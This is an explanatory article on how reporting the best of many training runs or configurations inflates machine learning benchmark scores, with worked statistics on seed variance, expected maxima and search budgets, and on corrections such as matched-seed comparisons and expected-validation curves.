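# Selective reporting in machine learning benchmark tables: how choosing the best run inflates comparisons, and what matched-seed ablations correct

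## What stands behind one number in a benchmark table

Machine learning programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with a fixed scoring method. A paper that proposes a new method usually contains a table of these scores, with a row for each method, a column for each benchmark and the best result in each column in bold. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in the field and remarked that much of the literature calls a method "better" because it has more bold numbers.

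Selective reporting means that authors choose the printed number from several they could have printed, either by looking at the results or by following a rule that depends on them. This can happen without bad faith, because developing a method consists largely of trying things and keeping what works, and someone then has to decide which score goes into the table. Readers need to know about the other scores to judge the comparison, but a table with one score per system "suppresses the execution history behind each cell" (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

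### One cell, unfolded

Here is an invented table of the usual kind. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| | Mathematics (30 questions) | Programming (500 tasks) | Reading (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40.0 | 61.2 | 78.3 |
| New method | **46.7** | **62.8** | **78.9** |

A cell in a benchmark table gives one method's score on one benchmark. The 46.7 comes from a model that answered 14 of 30 questions correctly, while the old method's model answered 12 correctly.

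Suppose both methods are ways of training a language model. Training sets the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It commonly starts with random weights, goes through example texts in a shuffled order, and adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch to bring the model's output closer to the desired one. The starting weights and the order of the texts come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes both, so training produces a different model.

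Training does not adjust some settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each shift), the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, so the user has to choose them. One full set of these choices is a configuration. A run is one complete training or evaluation of a method that ends in a score. Suppose the authors tried four learning rates with three seeds each, for a total of twelve runs. Beforehand, they had divided their data into a training set, a development set for comparing the twelve models, and the 30 test questions, which they kept back. Test examples that play no part in training, tuning or selection are called held-out data.

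The twelve models form a pool, the collection from which the reported result comes. The selection rule was to take the model with the highest development score. The model this rule picks is the selected system, and "best-of-pool" describes the highest score in a pool. Neither "selected system" nor "best-of-pool" is an established term. The selected system then answered the 30 questions once.

The authors could instead have averaged the three seeds at the best learning rate, or run all twelve models on the test questions and reported the highest score. Picking the highest test score tends to inflate the result even when the models are equally good. Each of these procedures produces a single figure with one decimal place, and readers cannot tell from the figure which procedure was used.

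### What a seed controls

Repeating the whole experiment would almost certainly change the 46.7. There are six kinds of reasons for this, and a seed controls only some of them.

| Source of variation | What can differ | Does a seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting point of training | Yes |
| Data order | The sequence in which examples arrive | Yes, if the code passes the seed to the shuffling step |
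| Data split | Which examples serve for training, development and testing | Only where the authors draw the split at random |
| Sampling of answers | Which of several likely words the model puts out | Mostly, on unchanged hardware and software |
| Hardware and software | Rounding, parallel processing, time and memory limits | No |
| Finite test set | Which questions the benchmark happens to contain | No |

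The qualifications in the right-hand column matter because two papers that both report "three seeds" may have varied different things. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate items on a computer screen, the seed determined the 8,000 training prompts, their order and the answers that the model sampled during training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, the seed set the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs went through the data in the same order. The paper therefore describes its standard deviations (the typical distance of a score from the average) as a lower bound.

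But varying only one source of randomness may not shrink the spread by much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models under each of three arrangements. The standard deviation of their loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Training amplifies small disturbances, so either source alone produced nearly the full spread, and the spreads from separate sources cannot be added to get the total.

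The same sensitivity explains why hardware matters, since different chips and programs round numbers in different places. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, identical seeds may still give different results across software releases, platforms and types of processor. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that scores on a mathematics benchmark differed by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds.

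When a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps, its score also depends on the machine's limits. In a February 2026 post, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the AI company Anthropic reported that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. The benchmark's maintainers have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0 to reduce such noise.

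The finite test set adds uncertainty even if every run gives the same result. A benchmark's n questions are a sample of the questions its makers might have used. If a model can answer a share p of that larger supply, its score on n of them has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the invented table, this is about 9 points in mathematics, 2 in programming and 0.6 in reading. By this measure, the new method's lead of 6.7 points in mathematics is no more reliable than its lead of 0.6 in reading.

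Rerunning a model with new seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured across three runs of one model. The paper cautions that these figures can't be used to decide whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions.

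Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put numbers on the division between the two kinds of luck. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two prompts. With N problems and R runs per problem, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

(σ² + μ/R) / N,

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs from problem to problem and μ measures the luck of a single attempt. More runs shrink only the term with μ. Since the models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts, that term was small to begin with, and for the median model even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by no more than 14%. Of 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the data could not separate 12.

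These figures hold for one benchmark at a low sampling temperature. They also apply only if the goal is to measure performance on problems similar to these 99. If only these 99 problems matter, σ² drops out of the error and repeating runs helps much more.

### Three questions a number may answer

Which of these sources count as error depends on what a person wants to know. Someone about to download a finished model wants to know how good that particular trained model is, so luck in its training doesn't count as error, because its effects come with the model. Measuring the model still takes care. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) ran trained game-playing programs for 100 games each, and the scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

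Someone who plans to train a new model by the same method will get a different model from the one in the table, so they need to know how the method performs on an average run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, the one model that was tested, from the procedure that made it. Most research on BERT, a language model from Google, had used a single released copy. Sellam's team trained 25 more with different initial weights and data orders, so that other researchers could average over them and draw conclusions about the procedure.

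A third reader plans to tune the method first and wants to know how well it performs after a stated amount of tuning. The answer depends on the tuning budget, meaning the number of configurations tried or the computation spent, so a score reported without one is not enough. The search for a good configuration also involves luck. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated such searches 20 times with everything else fixed, and the results varied on average about as much as they did with new initial weights. A full answer therefore requires repeating the search as well as the training. On their tasks, 100 such repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours for a single search followed by 100 trainings.

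Many disputes about benchmark results arise when readers take an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Usually, they treat a result about a model as a result about the method that produced it. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, cite a paper that called the winning model of a 2013 image-recognition contest the "year's best approach", though the contest had compared only models.

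They then showed how often the inference fails. For each of seven language tasks, they trained 100,000 models with the same method, split them at random into two groups as if they came from different methods, and compared models from the two groups on the test set with a standard significance test. The test should have found a difference in at most 5% of comparisons. For single runs it found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. When they compared the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on development data, the rate was still 9% to 29%. The significance test was sound, but it addressed whether one model would beat another on further data, and one often would even though both were trained with the same method.

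A gap between two runs' test scores does not always reflect a real difference in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their higher scores came from luck with particular images. Jordan did find real differences in quality between runs when training was short or unstable.

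### How far scores move from run to run

The problem first drew wide attention in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Bouthillier and colleagues later measured variation across five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, using 200 seeds for each source of variation. Drawing a different sample of the data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The total variation was of the same order as the improvements reported in successive papers.

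Language models brought a new difficulty, because some of the most cited tests of their reasoning are very short. AIME'24, from an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions and AMC'23 has 40, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on these tests with 20 seeds each. They did not retrain the models, so the scores varied only because of how answers were sampled. In their later standardised comparison, with ten seeds per model, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was mostly between 3 and 7 points. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME'24 and 84.9 ± 0.3 on MATH500, a longer test.

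That spread affected published claims. Open-RS is a set of three models made from the DeepSeek one by further reinforcement learning. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, the three models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, none significantly above the original. Of the similar models the team tested, only DeepScaleR showed a robust improvement across benchmarks. The team recommends at least ten seeds for tests this small.

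Measurements from 2026 of how much scores vary between runs range from a few tenths of a point to nearly eight, largely because some scores are averages over several benchmarks, which vary less. *QLPO* (2026), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points across three training seeds on an average of five benchmarks. Its accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are within the variation between seeds, but its 27% and 49% reductions in answer length are well outside it. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model gave averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

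The number of questions in a benchmark affects how much its scores vary between evaluations. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-language models, evaluated each model three times. Almost 90% of results varied by less than a point, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2.

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses the spread between seeds to calculate how much two runs of the same method can differ by chance. Its experiments cover 84 settings with two seeds each, and the two runs in a setting differed by 0.90 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected difference is 1.13 times the standard deviation of a single run, so that standard deviation is 0.80 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so two runs of the same method will differ by more than 2.2 points about one time in twenty.

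Agents' scores vary more between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, did not prevent this, and one such set-up still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two attempts at a task typically diverge within the first few percent of the text, after which the agent reads different files and tries different repairs. A gain of 2 or 3 points reported from a single run could therefore come from this variation alone.

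The largest figure comes from retraining. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, were teaching models to reason in Greek and for several weeks blamed the training texts for their flat accuracy scores. They built five more collections of text, which made no difference. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of these runs. Three runs are too few to show how often the low result occurs, but it was not an accident of the test questions, because that model also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. They calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, confirming their largest effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 runs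 on each side of the comparison, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both of which were beyond their budget.

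## How taking the best of many runs raises the score

If runs of one method differ by chance, the best of them scores above their average. The expected gap depends mainly on the number of runs and the spread of their scores, and it grows with both.

### The expected best of N runs

Suppose that N runs are independent and that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Let z be a score's distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. A single run scores below z with probability Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. The best run scores below z only if all N runs do, which has probability Φ(z)^N. The derivative of this expression, N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1), is the probability density of the best score, where φ is the bell curve itself. The average of z under that density is

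c(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

with the integral running over all values of z. In the original units, the expected best score is μ + c(N) × s. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general form of the integral that also covers the second-best score and every lower rank.

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the difference between them. That difference averages 1.13 standard deviations, so c(2) is half that, or 0.56. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* used the same 1.13 figure to estimate its noise. Larger pools need numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 runs.

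| Runs (N) | c(N) | Expected excess over the mean if s = 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 |

The chance baseline, c(N) × s, is the average gain that the best of N candidates would show if all were equally good.

On average, the worst run falls as far below the mean as the best rises above it, so the expected distance between them is 2c(N) × s. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives this distance as 3.08 standard deviations for 10 runs and 5.02 for 100. Readers can therefore estimate s when a paper reports only its best and worst scores. For example, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 10,000 seeds on an image-recognition task and found a gap of almost 2 points between the highest and lowest accuracy. The expected range for 10,000 normal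 scores is about 7.7 standard deviations, so s is about 0.26 points.

### Why the growth is slow

The best of those 10,000 runs would score about 1 point above the mean. The best of only 20 would score about half a point above it with one five-hundredth of the compute, so the first 20 runs produce about half of the inflation.

Each additional run raises the expected best score by less than the one before, for two reasons. Each of N interchangeable runs is equally likely to be the best, so the Nth run has only a 1/N chance of setting a new record. When it does set one, the margin is usually small, because the bell curve thins out ever faster away from the centre. Going from 1 run to 10 adds 1.54 standard deviations to the expected best score, the next 90 runs add 0.97, and another 100 add 0.24.

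A common approximation for this growth is s√(2 ln N). It is an upper limit on the expected best, even if the runs are correlated, but a poor estimate for small pools. At N = 10, it gives 2.15 standard deviations, while the true value is 1.54.

Averaging several selected runs still inflates the score. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning papers often reported the top few of a larger number of trials. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. A table entry labelled "mean of five runs" can therefore be inflated almost half as much as the score of the single best run.

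Scores can also be inflated when the runs are spread across several groups. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* points out that competing groups with similar methods may collectively search for a lucky seed without knowing it. If 20 groups each train one model and only the group with the highest score publishes, the expected inflation is the same as if one group had published the best of 20 runs.

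### Correlated runs and lopsided scores

The formula assumes independent runs. If every pair of runs instead has correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part shared by all runs and a part specific to that run, which has standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). The shared part shifts the best score and the mean equally, so the gap between them depends only on the run-specific parts and becomes c(N) × s × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of 20 runs exceeds the mean by 1.32 standard deviations instead of 1.87.

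An unusually easy set of test questions is a shared part of this kind because it raises every run's score. But researchers who calculate s from several runs on the same questions have already excluded it, and correcting for it again would understate the inflation. Correlation matters more when some runs are near-copies of others. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, resemble one another when they come from the same training, so the best of 100 checkpoints from five trainings will usually be less inflated than the best of 100 separate trainings.

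The shape of the distribution can matter as much as correlation. Suppose scores have a hard ceiling, and most runs finish just below it while a few fail badly. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, the best of N runs exceeds the mean by an average of (1 − 1/N) standard deviations, which is 0.95 for 20 runs and never reaches 1. If the distribution is reversed, so that most runs are mediocre and a few score far higher, the average gap is 2.60 standard deviations for 20 runs and 4.19 for 100. The three Greek-language runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos look more like the first case. One bad run produced most of the spread, so the best run was only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

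Scores may also fall into two clusters. Clary and colleagues found this for a program trained to play the Atari game Q\*bert. Its mean score of 2,425 was among the scores it achieved least often. If half the games land in the upper cluster, the best of five will land there 97% of the time, so the best score doesn't describe a typical game either.

### A lead between two equally good methods

Suppose a new method and a baseline both average 70.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. If researchers report the best of 20 runs for the new method and the mean for the baseline, the expected scores are 71.5 and 70.0. The new method appears to lead by about 1.5 points even though the two methods perform equally well.

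Reporting the baseline's best of three runs only partly corrects the comparison. The baseline's expected score rises to 70.7, and the false lead shrinks to about 0.8 points. The new method still scores higher 87% of the time, because the highest of the 23 interchangeable runs has a 20/23 chance of being one of the new method's 20.

Repeating the comparison is unlikely to expose the problem, because the best of 20 runs varies less than a single run does. Its standard deviation in this example is about 0.4 points. A second team that follows the same unequal procedure will therefore tend to find a similar lead and may take it as confirmation.

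With 20 runs each and the same mean and spread, neither method has an expected lead. If the spreads differ, the method with the larger spread appears better even when the means and numbers of runs are equal. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.8 points for the new method and 0.4 for the baseline, the best of 20 runs exceeds the mean by an average of 1.49 points for the new method and 0.75 for the baseline. The new method therefore appears to lead by about 0.75 points. With 100 runs each, the lead grows to 1 point. Even if the new method were half a point worse on average, it would still appear a quarter of a point better with 20 runs each.

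Clary and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, where the spread of scores across runs differs greatly between methods, choosing by the maximum favours variable methods over methods with a higher expected score. They add that choosing by the mean has a weaker form of the same bias, because an average over a few runs also depends on chance, and the average that chance raises most tends to come from a variable method. Comparing means avoids the bias only if researchers report every method's mean and don't pick among several.

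### How much of the excess lasts

So far, s has combined real differences in quality between trained models with luck on the particular test questions. To separate them, write a run's score as

score = μ + q + e,

where q is the lasting quality of that model compared with the method's average and e is its luck on this test set. Both average zero over many runs.

Suppose q has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and e of 0.8, and the two are independent. Variances add, so scores have a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 point, and the best of 20 runs exceeds the method's mean by 1.87 points on average. For normal variables, the expected lasting part of any excess is proportional to its share of the variance:

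0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64) × 1.87 = 0.67.

The selected model would therefore score about 0.67 points higher than an average run on fresh questions. The other 1.20 points would disappear, because they came from choosing a model that suited the old questions.

Selection inflation is the amount by which a selected score exceeds what the same choice would score on fresh data or fresh runs. Authors need to specify whether they mean fresh data or fresh runs, because the inflation can differ. In the example, it would be 1.20 points if the same model were tested on fresh data, but the full 1.87 if the method were trained again with a fresh seed.

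On a longer test, a larger share of the best run's advantage lasts. With four times as many questions, the standard deviation due to luck falls to 0.4 points and the expected excess falls to 1.35 points, but 0.93 points of that excess would now persist on new test data. The scores are less noisy, so the highest one more often belongs to a good model. In Jordan's image classifiers, by contrast, almost none of the best runs' advantage lasted.

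These calculations assume hindsight selection, which means choosing a run by the same score that is reported. If researchers choose the run on development data and report its score on held-out questions, the luck that helped it get chosen doesn't enter the reported score. With a development set the same size as the test set above, the held-out score would average 0.67 points above the method's mean. That score is an unbiased estimate for the selected model, but it still overstates what another run of the method would achieve on average.

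### Why the lasting part belongs to the run

The 0.67-point gain applies to one set of trained weights. Anyone who trains the method again draws a new value of q, which averages zero, so their expected score is μ. If the baseline's developers had also trained 20 models and kept the best, they would have gained the same 0.67 points, provided q varies as much for their method. The gain comes from training 20 times and choosing the best run, which takes about 20 times as much computing and works for almost any method.

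*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) defends choosing the seed in one situation, when researchers want to compare the best model obtainable from one architecture (a model's basic design) with the best obtainable from another, as on a leaderboard. Runs with other seeds would only add inferior models to that comparison, so the paper recommends optimising the seed like any other setting and judging the two winners by resampling the test questions. This is consistent if the claim concerns two finished models. But the researchers have to choose the seed on data other than the test questions, because a model's luck with those questions carries over to resamples of them.

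*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) also points out that if scores are normally distributed, there is no "best obtainable" model, only a best of 10 or a best of 1,000, because a normal distribution has no upper end. Accuracy does have a limit, but a model that reaches it may be too rare to matter. Readers can learn little about an architecture from a best score unless the researchers also report how many runs they chose from. Without that number, according to the paper, the claim amounts to "There once existed an instance of our model" that achieved a certain result.

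### Seed selection measured on 2,047 datasets

The largest direct measurement of the effect comes from tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a property. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) studied leakage, which occurs when information from test data is used to produce a result that should be independent of it. The study covered 2,047 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They had between 100 and 946,799 rows, with a median of 1,901.

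On each dataset, Roth ran a clean procedure and a leaky one that differed in only one way. Both split the data into the same five equal parts, called folds, and tested the model on each fold after training it on the other four. Differences between datasets therefore cancel out of each comparison. To study seed selection, Roth compared the best score across several seeds with their mean score.

The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An increase of 0.01 means that the model correctly orders one more positive-negative pair in every hundred.

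Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC on 92% of datasets, and by 0.045 on average across all of them. Roth had split the datasets in half beforehand, and the average increase was almost the same in each half, at 0.046 and 0.044.

A further experiment on 1,965 datasets varied the number of seeds from 5 to 100 for two kinds of model. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown with some randomness, so its predictions depend on the seed. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns, and its training problem has a single best solution that the computer reaches whatever the seed. Its scores did not change at all, and choosing among seeds gained nothing. The gain for random forests rose slowly:

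| Seeds tried | Measured gain in AUC, random forest | c(N) × 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.0162 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.0206 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.0236 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.0263 |

Roth fitted a logarithmic curve with two constants to these five averages. The expected-maximum formula (right-hand column) matches all five to three decimal places with only one constant, an average standard deviation of 0.0105 between seeds. It also correctly gives zero for a single seed, whereas the logarithmic curve gives 0.0055. A typical dataset had less noise than that average suggests; in a separate comparison of two clean procedures, the median standard deviation between random-forest seeds was 0.0027. Even so, changing the seed reversed which algorithm looked better in 10.4% of cases.

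### Two different figures for ten seeds

Taking the best of ten seeds raised the score by 0.045 in the first experiment and 0.016 in the second, and Roth does not explain the difference. By the formula, a gain of 0.045 requires a standard deviation of 0.029 between seeds, nearly three times the 0.0105 that fits the second experiment. Perhaps each seed in the first experiment controlled how the rows were divided into folds as well as the forest's own randomness, which would increase the spread. The seeds in the second experiment can't have controlled the folds, because the logistic regression scores would then have varied too. This explanation is a guess, and the raw result files that might settle it were not public when the paper appeared.

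Until then, 0.016 is the better documented figure for choosing among ten trainings of a random forest. Roth's web summary, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), mixes the two scales by pairing the gain of 0.045 for ten seeds with the logarithmic curve from the other experiment. It puts the gain for 100 seeds at 0.08, about three times the 0.026 in the paper. Scaling 0.045 by the growth measured between 10 and 100 seeds would give only about 0.073.

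### Larger datasets and other limits

Roth also measured how the gain from picking the best of ten seeds depends on the number of rows. The gain was 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.060 with 500, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.003 with 100,000. Roth concludes that the effect vanishes by about 5,000 rows because luck with a test set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows.

The gain clearly declines overall, but it does not follow that rule closely. It stayed level between 500 and 2,000 rows, when it should have halved, and then fell to 0.007 at 5,000 rows instead of about 0.037. The collection of datasets also changes at that point, from 239 to 152 larger ones, so some of the sudden drop may be due to easier or more stable datasets rather than the added rows.

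Roth assumes that all seeds produce equally good models (q = 0 in the terms used above) and therefore attributes the whole gain to luck. The experiments cannot test this assumption because they compare the best and the mean on the same data, and Roth lists it among the study's limitations. Fresh test rows would show how much of the gain lasts. When the pool contained different algorithms or settings instead of seeds, part of the gain persisted in large datasets because some candidates really were better.

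Choosing the best algorithm from a pool raised AUC by 0.013, whether the pool held 1, 5 or 11 algorithms. Roth attributes this to correlation, since algorithms tested on the same rows make similar errors and extra candidates hardly raise the maximum. Correlation could explain why the gain didn't grow with the pool, but not why it was already 0.013 with one algorithm, when there was nothing to choose from. Some other difference between the two procedures must have produced at least the gain seen with one algorithm.

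All of these measurements come from binary classification on tabular data, and none of the six main algorithms was a neural network, so neither the AUC gains nor the 5,000-row threshold can be applied to language models. The factor c(N) still applies if s is measured on the models in question and their scores are roughly normal. Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly found standard deviations of 3 to 7 points on AIME'24. At that spread, reporting the best of ten evaluations of one model would raise its score by about 5 to 11 points.

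## Searching over configurations with unequal effort

The runs in the previous section differed mostly by chance. Configurations also differ in quality, since a bad learning rate can ruin a good method, so part of the improvement from searching over them is real. Searching still distorts comparisons, because it can inflate the score of the chosen configuration and it favours whichever method researchers tune more.

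### Choosing on the test, on validation data or on other tasks

Suppose researchers try 20 configurations of a method, once each, and need one number for their table. The quickest way to get it is hindsight selection, which means scoring all 20 on the test questions and reporting the highest score.

They could instead score all 20 on a validation set (also called a development set), pick the best, and run only that one on the test questions, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate the reported score.

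Researchers could also take the configuration with the best average score on other tasks and apply it unchanged to the new benchmark. The resulting score indicates what users can expect if they have no labeled examples for tuning on their own task. It is usually lower because the researchers give up settings specifically suited to this task.

If scores are normally distributed, one formula covers all three procedures:

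expected reported score = μ + ρ × s × c(N).

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the configurations' test scores, c(N) is the expected-maximum factor from the previous section, and ρ is the correlation between the score used for choosing and the score reported. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* derives the formula for validation and test scores. The table applies it to the earlier example, where the standard deviations were 0.6 points for lasting quality and 0.8 for luck with the questions, so s is 1 point. The correlation for other tasks is an assumption.

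| Configuration chosen on | ρ | Reported score, in points above the average configuration | Part that lasts on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions | 1 | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| A validation set of the same size | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Other tasks | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

### Honest scores in an unfair comparison

Suppose that a new method and a baseline have the same spread of configurations, using the numbers above. The developers try 100 configurations of their own method and five of the baseline. They choose the best configuration of each on validation data and test it once. On average, the new method's winner scores 0.90 points above the average configuration and the baseline's winner scores 0.42 above it, so the new method appears to lead by about half a point.

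Neither test score is inflated. The new method's model is better, and its lead would hold on fresh questions. The error is crediting the method with a gain that came from 95 extra trials. More validation data would make the comparison worse, because a more reliable search benefits more from extra candidates. If the validation set were large enough to identify the best configuration every time, the lead wrongly credited to the method would grow to 0.8 points.

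A method's lead is more informative when that method had the smaller search budget. As Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work*, giving the winner more trials would not change the conclusion in that case. When the winner had the larger budget, its lead could come from the method, the budget or both.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. One method may require far more computation per trial than another. The methods may also have different settings to search, and years of experience with a popular method may have already narrowed the range of values worth trying. *Show Your Work* doubts that any simple rule can make such comparisons fair and focuses on reporting the search effort. In its sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, no more than 10% reported the number of configurations tried.

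### When tuning fits the noise

More tuning does not always produce a better model, because a validation score comes from a limited sample and a long search can fit that sample's peculiarities. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this on an artificial problem with unlimited data. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to score the model. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

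They found the same pattern on 13 standard datasets. Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, compares a new case with the training cases, and a width setting determines how close two cases must be to count as similar. The simple version used a single width, and the flexible version used a separate width for every input column. The flexible version is equivalent to the simple one when all its widths are equal, so its best configuration is at least as good. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, while the flexible version did on only one. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version scored better than the simple one on the selection criterion (37.0 versus 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% versus 16.7%).

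Cawley and Talbot also examined the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then splitting the same data into training and test parts to measure the error. This understated the error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, compared with repeating the tuning inside every training part, even though there were only two settings to tune. Many of these biases were as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

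Each dataset came with a set of random training and test splits, usually 100. Another shortcut, which many researchers used, was to tune on the first five splits and apply the median settings to all of them. When Cawley and Talbot tuned separately on every split, three similar classifiers, including kernel ridge regression, had average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 across the datasets, with no statistically significant difference. When they used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.23, significantly better than the other two, which each averaged 2.38.

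The shortcut also lowered the error in a simulation where no test case was ever reused, so the use of some test cases for tuning in other splits does not fully explain the result. The median of five searches is less noisy than the result of a single search, so the shortcut gives a classifier extra tuning effort that a user with one training set would not have. Using the shortcut for every classifier still made the comparison uneven, because on five of the 13 datasets it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival classifier. In a further experiment, it helped most where the selection criterion was least reliable.

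### The expected best score for each budget

*Show Your Work* proposes replacing the single best score with a curve that gives the expected best validation score for each number of trials. Researchers can calculate it from a search they have already run, provided they drew the configurations independently at random. Suppose the search had B trials. Sort their scores from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂, …, x_B. For a smaller budget of n trials, imagine drawing n scores from this list, putting each back before drawing the next. All n draws fall among the i lowest scores with probability (i/B)^n. The probability that xᵢ is the highest score drawn is therefore (i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n. Multiplying each score by its probability of being the highest and adding up the products gives the expected best:

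V(n) = Σ xᵢ × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n], summed over i from 1 to B.

Suppose five trials score 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. For n = 1, every score has probability 1/5, and the expected best is the mean, 74.4. For n = 2, the probabilities of each score being the best are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best is 76.3.

| Trials (n) | Expected best, drawing with replacement | Expected best, drawing without replacement |
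|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |

Two methods' curves of expected score against search budget can cross. *Show Your Work* reports 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task of grading film reviews. The network had the higher best validation accuracy, 40.5% against 39.8%, but logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials. Each trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so if the curves were plotted against time, logistic regression would stay ahead for longer.

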